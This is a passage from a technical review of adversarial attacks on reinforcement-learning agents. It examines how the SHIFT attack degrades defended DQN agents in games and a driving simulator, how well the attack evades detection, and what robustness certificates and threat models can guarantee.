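The table shows average returns over ten runs. Without an attack, an ordinary DQN scored 21.0 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway. The last column shows returns when SHIFT-O may alter only a quarter of the frames, chosen by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values.

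| Agent | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O, a quarter of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 19.6 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 27.6 |
| WocaR-RL | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 26.8 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 | 20.8 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 28.0 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 31.0 |

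In Pong, the agents trained for robustness lost nearly every point when SHIFT altered every frame. The comparison with older attacks is clearest in Freeway, where DP-DQN scored 29.0 under PGD at 15/255 and under PA-AD, and 27.2 when the screen was rotated by one degree. Its score fell to 21.8 and 10.6 under the two versions of SHIFT.

The results were similar in other environments. In Bank Heist, an ordinary DQN scored 680 without an attack, but no agent scored more than 20 when SHIFT altered every frame. In the driving simulator AirSim, an ordinary DQN scored 40.3 without an attack, while DMBP scored 20.8 under SHIFT-O and 6.2 under SHIFT-I.

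### "All known defenses"

Sun and colleagues write in their introduction that SHIFT can "break all known defenses" and lower the return by more than 50%. Their results support the milder claim in their NeurIPS abstract, that SHIFT "effectively breaks existing defenses".

The experiments covered five defences, but not RADIAL, SortRL or any agent with a smoothing certificate. GRAD and PROTECTED were left out because they would take too long to train on images.

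SHIFT sometimes cut the return by less than half. In Freeway, SA-DQN and WocaR-RL kept more than half of the ordinary agent's 34.1 points under every version of the attack tested. DMBP scored 31.0, or 91% of the ordinary agent's points, when SHIFT-O altered a quarter of the frames. In Doom, a shooting game, DMBP kept 65.4 of 75.4 points under the same condition, but its score fell to −185 when SHIFT-O altered every frame.

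These figures overstate how well the defences work in Freeway. The RADIAL variant that seemed to ignore the screen still scored 21.75, so if the game settings are comparable, an agent that keeps about 20 points under SHIFT does no better than one that ignores the screen.

When SHIFT-I attacks "a quarter of steps", it steers only those steps, but the agent sees false frames throughout because the imaginary episode continues unsteered in the rest. This probably explains why DMBP's score in Freeway fell to 14.6 in this setting, below the 19.2 it kept when SHIFT-I steered every frame.

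The evidence that SHIFT is hard to detect is weaker than the evidence that it does damage. Its frames had by far the lowest reconstruction error, but this was measured with the same autoencoder that SHIFT uses to improve its frames. Two detectors that look for unusual jumps between frames missed both versions of SHIFT, but they also missed PGD at 1/255 and the one-degree rotation. A third detector, designed to recognise images generated by diffusion models, flagged 97.6% of ordinary generated Pong frames but less than 4% of SHIFT's. Its training data included ordinary generated frames but none from SHIFT, so a defender who trained it on SHIFT's frames might catch many more. Sun and colleagues did not ask people to judge the frames.

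SHIFT also requires a powerful attacker, who knows the agent and its defence, sees the true state at every step and replaces the frame before the agent receives it. Generating one frame takes about 0.2 seconds on a good graphics card. Sun and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but it allows only about five frames a second.

### What the certificates still prove

None of these attacks refutes a certificate. Refuting a certificate of action consistency, for example, would require an observation *inside* the ball that changes the action. A frame with its pedestrian removed lies far outside a ball of radius 1/255, so the proof does not cover it. The attacks show instead that an agent can be unsafe even when no attack in the certified set works.

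Some of the missing changes can be added to the perturbation set. An attacker who may only rotate the screen by up to three degrees chooses only the angle, so a defender can divide the range of angles into small intervals and check each one. CARRL's defence against a shifted ball in Pong worked in a similar way. A proof for rotations would not cover blurring, and each further kind of change would need its own treatment.

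A smoothing certificate also covers any change whose l2 distance is small enough, including the removal of a pedestrian. Removing ten pixels of a pedestrian from one frame amounts to an l2 distance of 1.6. With 10,000 test episodes, policy smoothing can guarantee a 50% chance of success against this change only if the noise has a standard deviation of at least 0.46. That is almost half the range from black to white, so the noise might hide the pedestrian by itself. Covering 100 such frames would require a standard deviation ten times as large.

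Action consistency is the wrong goal when an attack changes the meaning of an observation. A car should act differently when a pedestrian is in front of it. An agent guaranteed to take the same action with and without the pedestrian would either hit people or stop at every empty crossing. The theory behind CAR-DQN rules out this conflict by assuming that no allowed change alters which action is best, and SHIFT is designed to violate that assumption.

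### Choosing the attacker

One can reply that the new attackers have too much freedom. If they can replace the whole observation with any other, it carries no reliable information about the state. A memoryless agent can then guarantee no more reward than it could get without observations, as with the coin-tossing agent in the three-state example. No better network or tighter proof can raise that limit, so an agent's defeat under these rules is little evidence of how well it was designed.

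The reply is correct for an unlimited attacker, and it explains why a useful certificate needs something the attacker can't control. Memory can sometimes provide this. An agent that saw a pedestrian a moment ago has reason to distrust an empty crossing, so memory should help against SHIFT-O. It doesn't help against a perfect illusory attack that begins with the first frame, unless the agent knows where it started. A second sensor is more dependable. If SHIFT-I makes it appear to a car that it has passed the crossing, but an untouched wheel sensor has recorded only half the distance, the car can brake.

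The reply is less convincing as a defence of the small ball. An attacker who has broken into the link between camera and agent can change any pixel by any amount, and would stay within 1/255 only for fear of detection, but often nobody is watching the frames. An attacker who can only act physically, by putting a sticker on a sign or knocking the camera, cannot set thousands of pixels individually but can easily cause a change larger than 1/255. The ball better describes small sensor errors, including the worst possible combination of them.

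A designer could instead start from the actual system and ask which sensors an attacker could reach, for how long, and what would expose the attack. Engineers can examine an assumption such as "the attacker controls the camera but not the wheel sensor" and protect it with hardware, but it is harder to say what would keep an attacker's perturbations within 1/255.

### Evidence from physical systems

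Korkmaz, Franzmeyer and colleagues, and the groups behind DP-DQN and SHIFT tested their attacks and defences only in games and simulators. The robot and vehicle experiments in the earlier comparisons also used only games and simulators. None of these experiments provides direct evidence of how an attack would affect a physical robot or car controlled by reinforcement learning.

The closest evidence comes from physical attacks, cited by Franzmeyer and colleagues, on image classifiers and on the cameras and laser scanners used for driving. These attacks show that people can interfere with what a machine perceives without access to its internal data. However, they targeted systems that recognise objects, not agents that choose a series of actions. A driving agent that relied on such a system would receive the false result as its observation, but whether it would crash depends on its other sensors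 and on how long the error lasts.

In *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2022) classified more than 50 papers on attacks and defences and examined how far they apply to driving. They warn that an attacker could make a car that learned its driving policy through reinforcement learning crash or cause a traffic jam. They also note that researchers had tested reinforcement learning agents against only some of the known attacks on classifiers.

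The simulator in SHIFT's driving experiment leaves out much of what a real car would face. The agent sees the street through a single camera, as a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels in which a pedestrian may be a small blur. A real car may have several cameras and other sensors, and an attacker would have to alter all of them consistently at a much higher resolution, which would make the attack harder. But a real car would also have to cope with dirt, glare and slightly misaligned cameras, and Korkmaz's results with rotations suggest that small faults of this kind can do harm even without an attacker.
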